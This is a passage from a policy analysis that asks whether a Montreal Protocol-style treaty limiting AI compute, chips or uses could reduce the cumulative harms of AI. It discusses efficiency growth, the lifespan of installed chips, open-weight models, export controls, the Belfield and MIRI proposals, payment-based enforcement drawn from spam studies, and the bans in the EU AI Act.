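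According to Zhu, the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models reason at length and use more tokens per task. The number of completed tasks may therefore grow more slowly than the formula implies, at least while buyers prefer better answers to more answers.

The best current estimate of *g* is probably from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tries to separate efficiency from other influences on price. It looks at open-weight models, which any company can host, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices. It finds that efficiency gains alone cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about 3 each year. Estimates for training are similar or higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on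 how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

A treaty that counted operations would also miss some chip improvements. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's raw computing power grew only 2.6× over the same period, so each counted operation per second supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier.

Efficiency growth may also be speeding up as AI takes over more of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the increase, and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, two years of gains would arrive in one. A *g* of 3 would become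 9, and efficiency gains would cancel out a 50 per cent cut in less than four months.

### Could a limit slow the research?

Developers test new ideas on the same chips that a treaty would limit, so a cut in compute might reduce *g*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some evidence for this, finding that many of the gains appear only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the decade could be only 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. At that rate, efficiency gains would take more than two years to offset a 50 per cent cut in compute.

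But no plausible treaty would push training down to that scale, which is a billionth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that the drag on progress would be small if compute merely stopped growing. The reasoning is that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much.

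In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled a world in which compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed while AI does a growing share of the research. In 49 per cent of the simulations, progress accelerated and kept accelerating. The biggest unknown was how fast efficiency improves, which accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. A freeze on compute might therefore slow efficiency research a lot or hardly at all. A deep cut would presumably slow it more, but Tadepalli did not model one.

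Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research directly if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months. One method would be to track leading researchers and interview them regularly. That might be possible while few people can advance the field, but it would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. The Montreal Protocol never needed to restrict research. Its parties wanted chemists to do as much of it as possible, because better chemistry made the limits easier to meet.

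### What a temporary limit could achieve

Some harms may require the most capable models, which are becoming more expensive to run even as any given level of ability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. A limit on compute would keep their newest abilities scarce for a while. But Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by a factor of about 75 a year, slowing to 4.7 a year two years later. An ability that only large companies can afford this year may be cheap next year. Other uses, such as writing fake reviews or answering routine emails, don't require a leading model.

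The better argument for a limit is that it would also stop compute from growing. If the world's computing power kept growing to 2.6 times its previous level each year and efficiency tripled each year, activity would be about 475 times its present level after three years. With compute frozen, it would be 27 times. That is still a huge increase, but the treaty would have delayed most of the growth.

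How useful the delay is depends on the harm. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the damage comes from lost income that displaced workers have not yet replaced, so slower automation helps by reducing the number of people looking for work at once. Schools could use the time to work out how to teach students who have a chatbot at home. For institutions that all rely on the same few models, a delay helps only if someone uses it to diversify.

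CFC producers also needed time, but they used it to bring substitutes to market, which reduced the world's need for CFCs. Demand for compute, however, would be at least as high after five years of limits as it was before.

### Chips already installed

The longer existing chips last, the longer a limit on sales would take to have an effect. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, though a chip can fail sooner or stay useful for longer.

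Most of the world's AI chips are also quite new. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years, a treaty stops all sales, and efficiency keeps tripling.

| Years after sales stop | Computing power still working | Activity compared with the start |
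|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 3 times |
| 2 | 95% | 9 times |
| 3 | 85% | 23 times |
| 4 | 61% | 49 times |
| 5 | None | None |

Even a total ban on chip sales would have almost no visible effect for four years, and would then shut everything down within about a year. In practice the end would be less abrupt, because chips fail at different ages and owners who couldn't buy replacements would take good care of the ones they had.

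An old refrigerator holds a fixed amount of CFC, but an installed chip does more work every time somebody improves the software.

Governments could at least find most of these chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A treaty could limit the hours these chips run or require their owners to switch off a share of them. But that would take away the use of equipment companies had bought legally, which the Montreal negotiators were careful not to do.

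Barnett points out that states might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. Announcing cuts years in advance gave chemical companies time to prepare, but doing the same for chips could set off a rush to buy. Barnett also recommends that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards rented compute, so that the hardware stays where inspectors can find it.

### Open-weight models already copied

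The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett notes that even if everyone who had copied one agreed to delete it, no one has found a way to verify the deletion. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. By then the best closed model scored 368, and companies may have had stronger unreleased ones.

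The gap varies with the measure and the date. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months from January 2026 onward. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card are further behind, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of them trailed by a year or less. A treaty that listed only data-centre chips would not cover people who run models on gaming hardware.

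Users of open-weight models escape the supplier's control, but they still need chips, so a shortage of compute would affect them too. Fortune reports that only 3.6 per cent of businesses on the payments platform Ramp use open or Chinese models. That share could rise quickly if a treaty made hosted models scarce or expensive.

If governments banned new open-weight releases, the existing open models would fall further behind closed ones. But they would still be good enough for most of the work that causes type-2b harms, and people would keep making them more efficient through further training and better software.

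### What would do the job of compute?

Efficiency gains can offset any cut in compute short of a complete phase-out. Governments could phase out CFCs completely because other chemicals replaced them in refrigeration and foam-making, but it is hard to think of a substitute for compute.

People can do much of the work that AI does now, since they did it before. If the harm is lost jobs, returning that work to people would be the purpose of the phase-out. But a hospital that uses AI to read scans probably does so because it cannot hire enough radiologists, and some AI work, such as translating every message on a website as it is written, would cost too much for people to do.

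Ordinary software and small specialised models could handle some tasks with very little computing, much as pumps replaced CFCs in some spray cans. Pumps worked well for hairspray but could not replace the CFCs in refrigerators. Narrow tools would likewise be only a partial substitute for a chatbot, which is useful mainly because it can attempt almost anything.

A limit on compute would fail because companies could switch to more efficient general models, which are the most complete substitute for compute. A company that got the same answers from a tenth of the chips would use 90% less compute and still cause the same harm.

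Better substitutes may come from designing the product differently. For example, the chatbot that gave Turkish students hints instead of answers offered much of the benefit with much less damage. But it needs the same hardware as the harmful version, so a limit on chips would give nobody a reason to prefer it.

A schedule for compute would therefore have to be a phase-down, like the one for HFCs. A phase-down suits HFCs because the remaining 15 or 20 per cent will do the same damage per tonne in 2050 as it does now. But if *g* is 3, the remaining 15 per cent of the world's compute would do as much work as the original 100 per cent after about 21 months.

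### A crackdown on drug ingredients

American drug policy offers some evidence of what happens when a government restricts an input and people still want the product. Methamphetamine producers depend on a few precursor chemicals, some of which are also used in cold medicines. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studies what happened after the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals in mid-1995.

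The price of methamphetamine immediately tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

Four months later, methamphetamine was as cheap as before. Within a year and a half it was nearly as pure again, and arrests and admissions to hospitals and treatment programmes had climbed most of the way back.

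This supports part of the case for a Montreal-style list. The government reached many users by controlling a few ingredients, without having to find each user, and their health improved. But the improvement did not last, presumably because users still wanted the drug and producers found other sources of the ingredients. CFC smugglers, by contrast, faced a shrinking market as more cars and refrigerators were designed for new refrigerants.

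Later laws restricted sales of the cold medicines themselves. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Permanent rules can evidently cause a lasting decline in one way of making a product, though the number of laboratories does not measure how much of the drug people took.

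Illegal suppliers would find advanced chips much harder to replace than drug ingredients. A new chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that only ASML makes. Most AI users are also law-abiding companies, which would obey a limit. But they could legally get around it by waiting for more efficient software. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a single 50 per cent cut in compute would reduce AI activity for about eight months, twice as long as the price of methamphetamine took to recover.

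## Could trade restrictions bring countries into an agreement on AI inputs?

A limit on compute would achieve even less if companies could move their work to data centres in countries that had not accepted the limit. Chemical companies could have moved CFC production in the same way, so Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with countries outside the treaty. The United States and China already restrict trade in AI technology, but neither uses these restrictions to bring other countries into an agreement.

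### Today's controls compared with Article 4

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,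 Brazil and Thailand, because chips might be diverted from there, but exempts buyers with American headquarters.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of speed. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. This makes some sense for training, since 758 H100s would need between five months and about a year, depending on how efficiently they ran, to reach the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. But the threshold leaves room for a lot of everyday use. If one chip can write a million fake reviews in 22 hours, as in the earlier example, a data centre just under the threshold could write about 800 million a day.

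China published its own draft list in October 2026. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that developers have already made public would be exempt.

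A commerce ministry spokesperson says in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that new open-source releases would get an automatic licence. Under 商务部's announcement (2026), exporters must register each transfer with the ministry until the final list takes effect, giving the buyer, destination, intended use and value.

| | Article 4 | US rule | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Listed chemicals | Advanced AI chips | 23 AI technologies |
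| Whom it restricts | Countries outside the treaty | Companies from named countries, and data centres that serve them | Foreign recipients in general |
| How to regain access | Join, or prove full compliance | Apply for a licence | Apply for a licence, if the technology is not banned outright |
| Finished products | Bans listed products that contain the chemicals | Covers chips inside foreign-made equipment | Exempts products made with the technology |
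| Limits at home | Phase-out schedule | None | None |

The Montreal Protocol's members limited their own use of the controlled chemicals, and under Article 4 other countries had to do the same or lose trade in them. The American rule offers China no such choice. It is meant to keep computing power from a rival, so a Chinese promise to use less AI would not get it lifted. China's ministry says its own list is not aimed at any particular country, which is closer to Article 4 in form, but the list sets no standard that a foreign country could meet to avoid the restrictions.

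The Chinese list would also change in the opposite direction from Montreal's, because the ministry plans to remove technologies once they are out of date. This makes sense for protecting a technical lead, but a list meant to reduce cumulative harm would have to cover old technologies for as long as people used them, just as the Protocol covered CFC-12, which was over fifty years old when it was listed.

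### What the controls have achieved

The new American rule may slow China's leading developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3, and K4 might not appear until mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

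Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed its November date for a new model, and the rule could push the release into 2027. But part of the delay is because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

These delays affect new models but do not stop anyone from using old ones, and the rule does not reduce the number of chips in the world. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. One month's prices are weak evidence, especially since AI shares were also falling. Still, if Chinese companies give up chips and others rent them for less, the harm from everyday use moves elsewhere and may not shrink.

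Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as an H100, they would be less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale would hardly affect a limit on the world's total compute, but it could seriously undermine a policy of keeping one country from training a leading model, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

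The controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips, which may make access to chips a weaker incentive to join a later treaty. In the earlier example of a trade ban, joining cost a country 3 units and total exclusion cost it 10, so it joined once 30 per cent of its trade partners had. If its own chip industry reduced the cost of exclusion to 4, it would wait until 75 per cent had joined (3 ÷ 4). If that cost fell to 2, it would never join, because joining would cost more than total exclusion.

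### The Secure Chips Agreement

The closest proposal to Article 4 comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met certain safeguards. An International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and check compliance. A country that fell short could regain access by meeting the safeguards later.

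Belfield's main model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without inspections. The proposed agreement would start with a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Audits would come next, followed by security features built into the chips. In the last phase, members would start refusing to supply countries that stayed out.

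The arrangement is meant to prevent unsafe or secret training of the most powerful models. A country that met every safeguard could still buy as many chips as it liked for uses such as answering emails or writing advertisements. To turn the arrangement into a Montreal-style treaty, its members would have to limit the total number of chips.

Belfield argues that countries could not easily get around the agreement by stockpiling chips, because chips become outdated within a few years. This is true for a company competing to build the best model, but much less so for everyday use, where better software lets an old chip do more work each year.

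### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter arrangement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone, perhaps for decades, from building AI that is smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that such AI would probably kill everyone.

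Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, because otherwise better methods would soon make small training runs dangerous.

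MIRI's detailed clauses appear in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the same argument. Several of them would suit a Montreal-style limit:

- Each country submits a register of its chips within 120 days and updates it every 90 days.
- Inspectors get 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.
- A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify that someone has destroyed it.
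- The head of the agency can change a threshold at once in an emergency, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it.

The register would cover old chips as well as new ones, so it would avoid the Protocol's difficulty with CFCs in old equipment. Emergency changes would also be much faster than the Protocol's adjustments.

The draft treats outsiders far more harshly than Article 4 does. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Even ordinary chips would need authorization if they were made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, as the chips in modern phones are. Only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a country could not earn an exemption by complying without joining. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb an outsider's data centres.

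These measures follow from MIRI's concern that one hidden project could kill everyone, which would make any cheating unacceptable. A treaty on cumulative harms could still work with some cheating, and it would be very hard to justify bombing a data centre because it was replacing office workers.

Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement would also help with mass unemployment. It would probably prevent job losses that depend on more capable models. But it deliberately allows people to keep using existing AI, so it would do little to prevent job losses from those models.

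### How inspectors could check

Chips are easier to trace than CFCs in one respect, because each chip can have its own serial number. Belfield also describes a way to check a chip's location. An inspector sends the chip a coded question and times the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip far away.

Unregistered chips are easier to find when many are in one place. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000, and fewer than 100 might be very hard to find. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach MIRI's lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The same chips could generate about 17 million fake reviews a day.

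Inspectors under MIRI's proposal would have to distinguish permitted uses of existing models from forbidden training. Security features that could do this remotely might take two to five years to develop. An unweighted limit on compute would be easier to verify, since inspectors would need to know only how many chips a company had and how long they ran. Electricity use would give a rough check. If governments wanted to count harmful uses more heavily than useful ones, they would again have to know what each chip was doing.

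### Would exclusion bring countries in?

Enforcing a ban on chip exports would require agreement from only a few countries. Belfield names five places that control the important steps of the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Most other countries would lose little by joining. If the compute that existed at the end of 2025 was distributed among countries like deliveries since 2022, the United States had one H100-equivalent for every 24 people, while countries other than the United States and China had about one for every 1,800. Countries with so little compute might readily accept a limit in return for a reliable supply, particularly if the limit let them catch up.

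A trade ban attracts members only while membership gives them more compute than they could get outside the agreement. In the table, a country gets 10 units of benefit from a full supply of chips and proportionally less from a smaller one. The table leaves out the harm that the treaty prevents.

| Members' limit | Benefit inside | Benefit outside, with no chip industry | Benefit outside, if the country can make 30% of its chips |
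|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 3 |

As members tighten the limit, a country with its own chip industry eventually does better by leaving. At a limit of zero, no country would lose anything by being excluded. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because members who gave up CFCs could keep food cold with substitutes and still sell each other refrigerators. Compute has no substitute, so trade restrictions would be less useful the stricter the limit.

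### Could the United States and China both join?

A limit without China would probably not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would catch up in about six months. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American models. If the United States stayed out, the limit would not cover the country with most of the world's AI chips.

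Belfield thought in 2024 that an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and fears of spying. Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the founding members, but concede that neither was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those steps address accidents and war, where each side has an obvious interest in the other's restraint. It is less clear why either would give up economic growth to protect the other's office workers.

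Military competition makes an agreement on AI inputs even harder to reach. Armies used halons to put out fires in tanks, but no army gained an advantage over another by using more of them. A country that keeps more AI compute than its rivals may get better intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and weapons. Governments could exempt military computing from a limit, but the exempted chips could also do civilian work, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into a military data centre to check for this.

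A country outside the agreement would also gain commercially. If members limited their compute, its companies could use AI to do accounting or write software more cheaply and sell the results to members, who would then lose the jobs anyway.

Governments have some reason to act alone. A country that limits AI in schools protects its own students' skills whatever other countries do, whereas every country's emissions damaged the same ozone layer. But a country can deal with this kind of problem through its own education policy, without a chip treaty or a trade ban.

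### Services that never pass through customs

AI output is even harder to stop at a border than the circuit boards washed in CFC-113, which the parties to the Protocol decided not to ban. A translation made on a non-member's chips looks the same as one made on a member's, and it arrives over the internet without passing through customs.

China's draft would deliberately leave this route open by letting Chinese developers sell answers abroad while the technology behind those answers stayed under control. The American rule does restrict access over the internet, but by regulating whoever supplies the chips rather than inspecting what the chips produce.

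A treaty could copy that method and deny chips to data centres in non-member countries that served members' customers. Members could also forbid their companies to pay AI suppliers in those countries, and check invoices. That would work against a large bank that bought AI services openly, but not if the bank hired a foreign accounting firm that used AI itself, since the bank might not know the firm was using it. Denying chips also would not affect a non-member that could make its own.

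### Are the economic stakes too large?

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI proposal, has contrasted a CFC market worth about $10 billion with Nvidia's market value of $4 trillion. He is comparing a year's sales with the price of a whole company, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

A fairer comparison can start from DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs and got about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. Its revenue in 1987 was about $30 billion. That implies CFC sales of $600 million for DuPont and $2.4 billion for the world. The world total is roughly $7 billion in today's money, compared with the $194 billion or so of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the year to January 2026.

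DuPont's shares at the end of 1987 were worth less than a year of its sales. If investors valued the world's CFC business the same way, it was worth at most about $7 billion in today's money.

| Measure | CFCs | AI chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $7 billion | $194 billion (Nvidia only) | 28 |
| Sales as a share of world output | 0.014% | 0.17% | 12 |
| Value of the business | At most $7 billion | $4 trillion (Nvidia only) | Over 570 |
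| Equipment affected | $400 billion | Up to $440 billion | About 1 |

The last row compares a 1986 industry estimate of the value of American equipment that relied on CFCs with the value of the AI chips that five large American companies owned at the end of 2025. The chip figure uses a price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, which is too high for newer models. The CFC figure came from companies that opposed regulation, so it may also be too high.

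Scher is right that far more money is at stake in AI than in CFCs, but how much more depends heavily on the measure. Stock market value is probably the best guide to how hard the industry would fight a limit, because it includes the growth that investors expect and a limit would prevent. The value of equipment is a better guide to the disruption a limit would cause, and by that measure CFCs were not a small problem.

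Large costs do not rule out a treaty if the benefits are larger. The United States expected benefits worth about 65 times the cost of replacing CFCs. No comparable estimate exists for cumulative AI harms, so a government would be accepting a known loss without knowing how much it would gain.

### What would a fund pay for?

The Multilateral Fund could pay for a refrigerator factory's new equipment, but a company that gives up compute has no comparable expense to claim. Its loss is the work it can no longer do, which nobody could audit reliably.

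The Fund sometimes pays for lost profits when an HFC plant closes, but compensating chip makers this way would be unworkable, because one year of Nvidia's data-centre sales is over 40 times the total the Fund has ever approved.

Registers and inspections would cost less. Under MIRI's draft, compulsory contributions based on the United Nations scale would pay for the agency, much as they do for the Fund. Voluntary contributions could fund safety research and help members use safe AI. A fund for cumulative harms could also pay for measures that reduce the damage directly, such as retraining workers or developing tutoring software that gives hints instead of answers.

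Poorer countries would probably want access to AI most of all. Scher and colleagues suggest offering it as a reason to join, and Belfield's agency would share benefits as well as enforce safeguards. Renting 100,000 H100s for these countries at $3 an hour would cost about $2.6 billion a year, about 20 times the Multilateral Fund's average spending. Those chips would provide only 0.5 per cent of the compute that existed at the end of 2025.

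Such compensation would consist of the same input the treaty limits. The Protocol similarly let Article 5 countries use CFCs for longer, and a compute treaty could let poor countries' use grow while rich countries' use fell. But China has Article 5 status and has received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country. An American government that licenses chips to keep them from Chinese companies is very unlikely to pay for China to have more of them.

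## Could the list name services or uses instead of hardware?

A limit on chips affects every use of AI, harmful or not. Governments could instead list things closer to the harm, such as the services that AI users need to reach customers and collect money, particular uses of AI, or product features that have a safer alternative. But a list closer to the harm requires regulators to know more about what people are doing, a requirement the Montreal Protocol's negotiators mostly avoided.

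### Services that many sellers need

People who make money from the public with AI usually need services from other companies. A phone app needs an app store, a channel of machine-made videos needs an advertising network, and an online shop needs a card payment processor. Many of these businesses also rent a hosted model. A few large companies dominate each of these services, and they can close a customer's account.

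Some of the best evidence on this kind of control comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced how a spam email led to a sale. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and followed them to shops selling medicines, software and imitation luxury goods. They found only 45 sales programmes behind about 69,000 domain names. These programmes ran the shops and paid spammers a commission.

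The researchers then tried to buy something 120 times, using a new card for each order so that the card issuer's records would show which bank received the money. Of these orders, 76 got as far as authorization, and they went through only 13 banks. Three banks served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. (That figure measures the volume of spam, not revenue.)

Spammers could easily replace most other things they needed. A domain name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But a new account for card payments took at least five days to arrange, and often longer. A bank that closed an account could also keep some of the seller's takings.

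Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon began to exploit this weakness. They bought a counterfeit and reported it to the card network, which told the seller's bank to act or face a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results in *Priceless*, using 429 successful orders from 40 programmes over two years. The table shows what happened to a programme's next order after one of its payment accounts went out of use.

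| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them over $1 million in withheld takings. They seem to have done little to stop sales altogether, though the results differed between software and medicines. Among software accounts, 38 per cent of those with a complaint (6 of 16) had no further successful orders, compared with 18 per cent of those without one. For medicines, the shares were 13 per cent with a complaint and 18 per cent without. These samples are small.

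Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The software campaign targeted every programme and every new account the programmes opened, while complaints about medicines were less thorough. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, reports in *Spamwars* (2013) that 90 per cent of the counterfeit software programmes shut down after Microsoft began complaining.

The surviving sellers adapted. Only a brand's owner could complain, so some sellers dropped the brands whose owners did and kept selling copies of others. Some demanded a scan of the buyer's driving licence to keep investigators out, but this drove away real customers too. One spammer reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were still going through. The share of medicine sales carrying a false business category rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to about 70 per cent by mid-2012. One software seller took payments through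 the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

Customers adapted less readily than sellers. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examined the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When the service lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Cryptocurrency is more familiar now, so the effect might be weaker.

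### Which AI harms depend on these services?

Payment companies, app stores and advertising networks could help with AI harms that involve selling or showing advertisements to the public, such as fake reviews, large volumes of cheap video and many scams. A companion chatbot that encourages dependence usually needs an app store and a way to collect subscriptions.

These services have no such control over a firm that replaces its own clerks with AI. The firm gains by saving on wages, and its payment for AI looks like any other software bill. A student who uses AI instead of learning to write isn't selling anything. The supplier of a hosted model could count both kinds of use but would have no obvious reason to refuse them.

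The campaign against spam also depended on companies that were losing money and wanted to complain. No company owns the public's trust in what people read, so a government agency would probably have to make the test purchases for many AI harms.

### Banning particular uses

The EU's AI Act already has a short list of banned uses. The first bans, on uses such as social scoring and reading the emotions of workers or students, took effect in February 2025. A law passed in July 2026 extended the list from eight practices to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

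The AI Act's two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) suggests that states could put a similar list in a treaty and add to it over time. Baker thinks the main advantage of this approach is its simplicity, and the main weakness is that it does little about systems that malfunction while doing something permitted.

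A more basic problem is that most cumulative (type-2b) harms come from ordinary uses that are not wrong in themselves. A ban makes sense when each act is wrong, such as making a sexual image of someone without their consent. Other uses can also keep growing after a ban, as they did after CFCs were banned in spray cans.

Bans on uses also require much more evidence than limits on inputs. To check a country's CFC-12, a regulator needs the chemical's name and the number of tonnes. To enforce the ban on sexual images, the regulator has to answer several questions, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out:

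- Does the image realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity?
- Did that person freely and explicitly consent?
- Did the supplier intend the system to make such images? If not, were they a foreseeable and repeatable result, and did the supplier lack adequate safeguards?
- Did the user mean to make such an image? Accidents do not count.

The ban on manipulation is even harder to enforce. According to *Forbudt brug af AI*, guidance from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the ban applies only when a system uses a harmful technique, makes people do something they otherwise would not have done, and causes significant harm. Harm can count as significant because it affects many people, so the ban might cover some cumulative damage. But proving the change in behaviour could be very difficult. Even with a control group, Velez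 and colleagues could not clearly detect the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

Early enforcement has been modest. Denmark's agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). In May, Italy's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor, a start-up whose software analysed workplace chat messages to infer employees' stress, but did not fine it (PPC Land, *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws*, 2026). The authority cited both the AI Act and privacy law. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen describes the ban on reading emotions as covering biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, so the ban may not cover a tool that reads only written messages.

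Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their suppliers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers could make hosted models a practical point of control. But the first test of enforcement concerns incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), not the effects of everyday use.

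### Phasing out harmful features

The AI Act also requires suppliers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In effect, this sets a date for phasing out unmarked synthetic media, though the four extra months for existing systems are very short by the Protocol's standards.

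Marking AI-generated pictures has some of the advantages that made CFCs suitable for a phase-out. A marked picture can look the same as an unmarked one, so most people lose nothing by switching. Inspectors can request a thousand pictures from a model and count how many carry a mark, without needing to know why people use the model. Marking also works no matter how little compute a picture takes to generate.

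Cheaper AI would still make any gaps more serious. If 90 per cent of synthetic media carried a mark and the total tripled every year, the unmarked tenth would be as large as the original total after about 25 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years).

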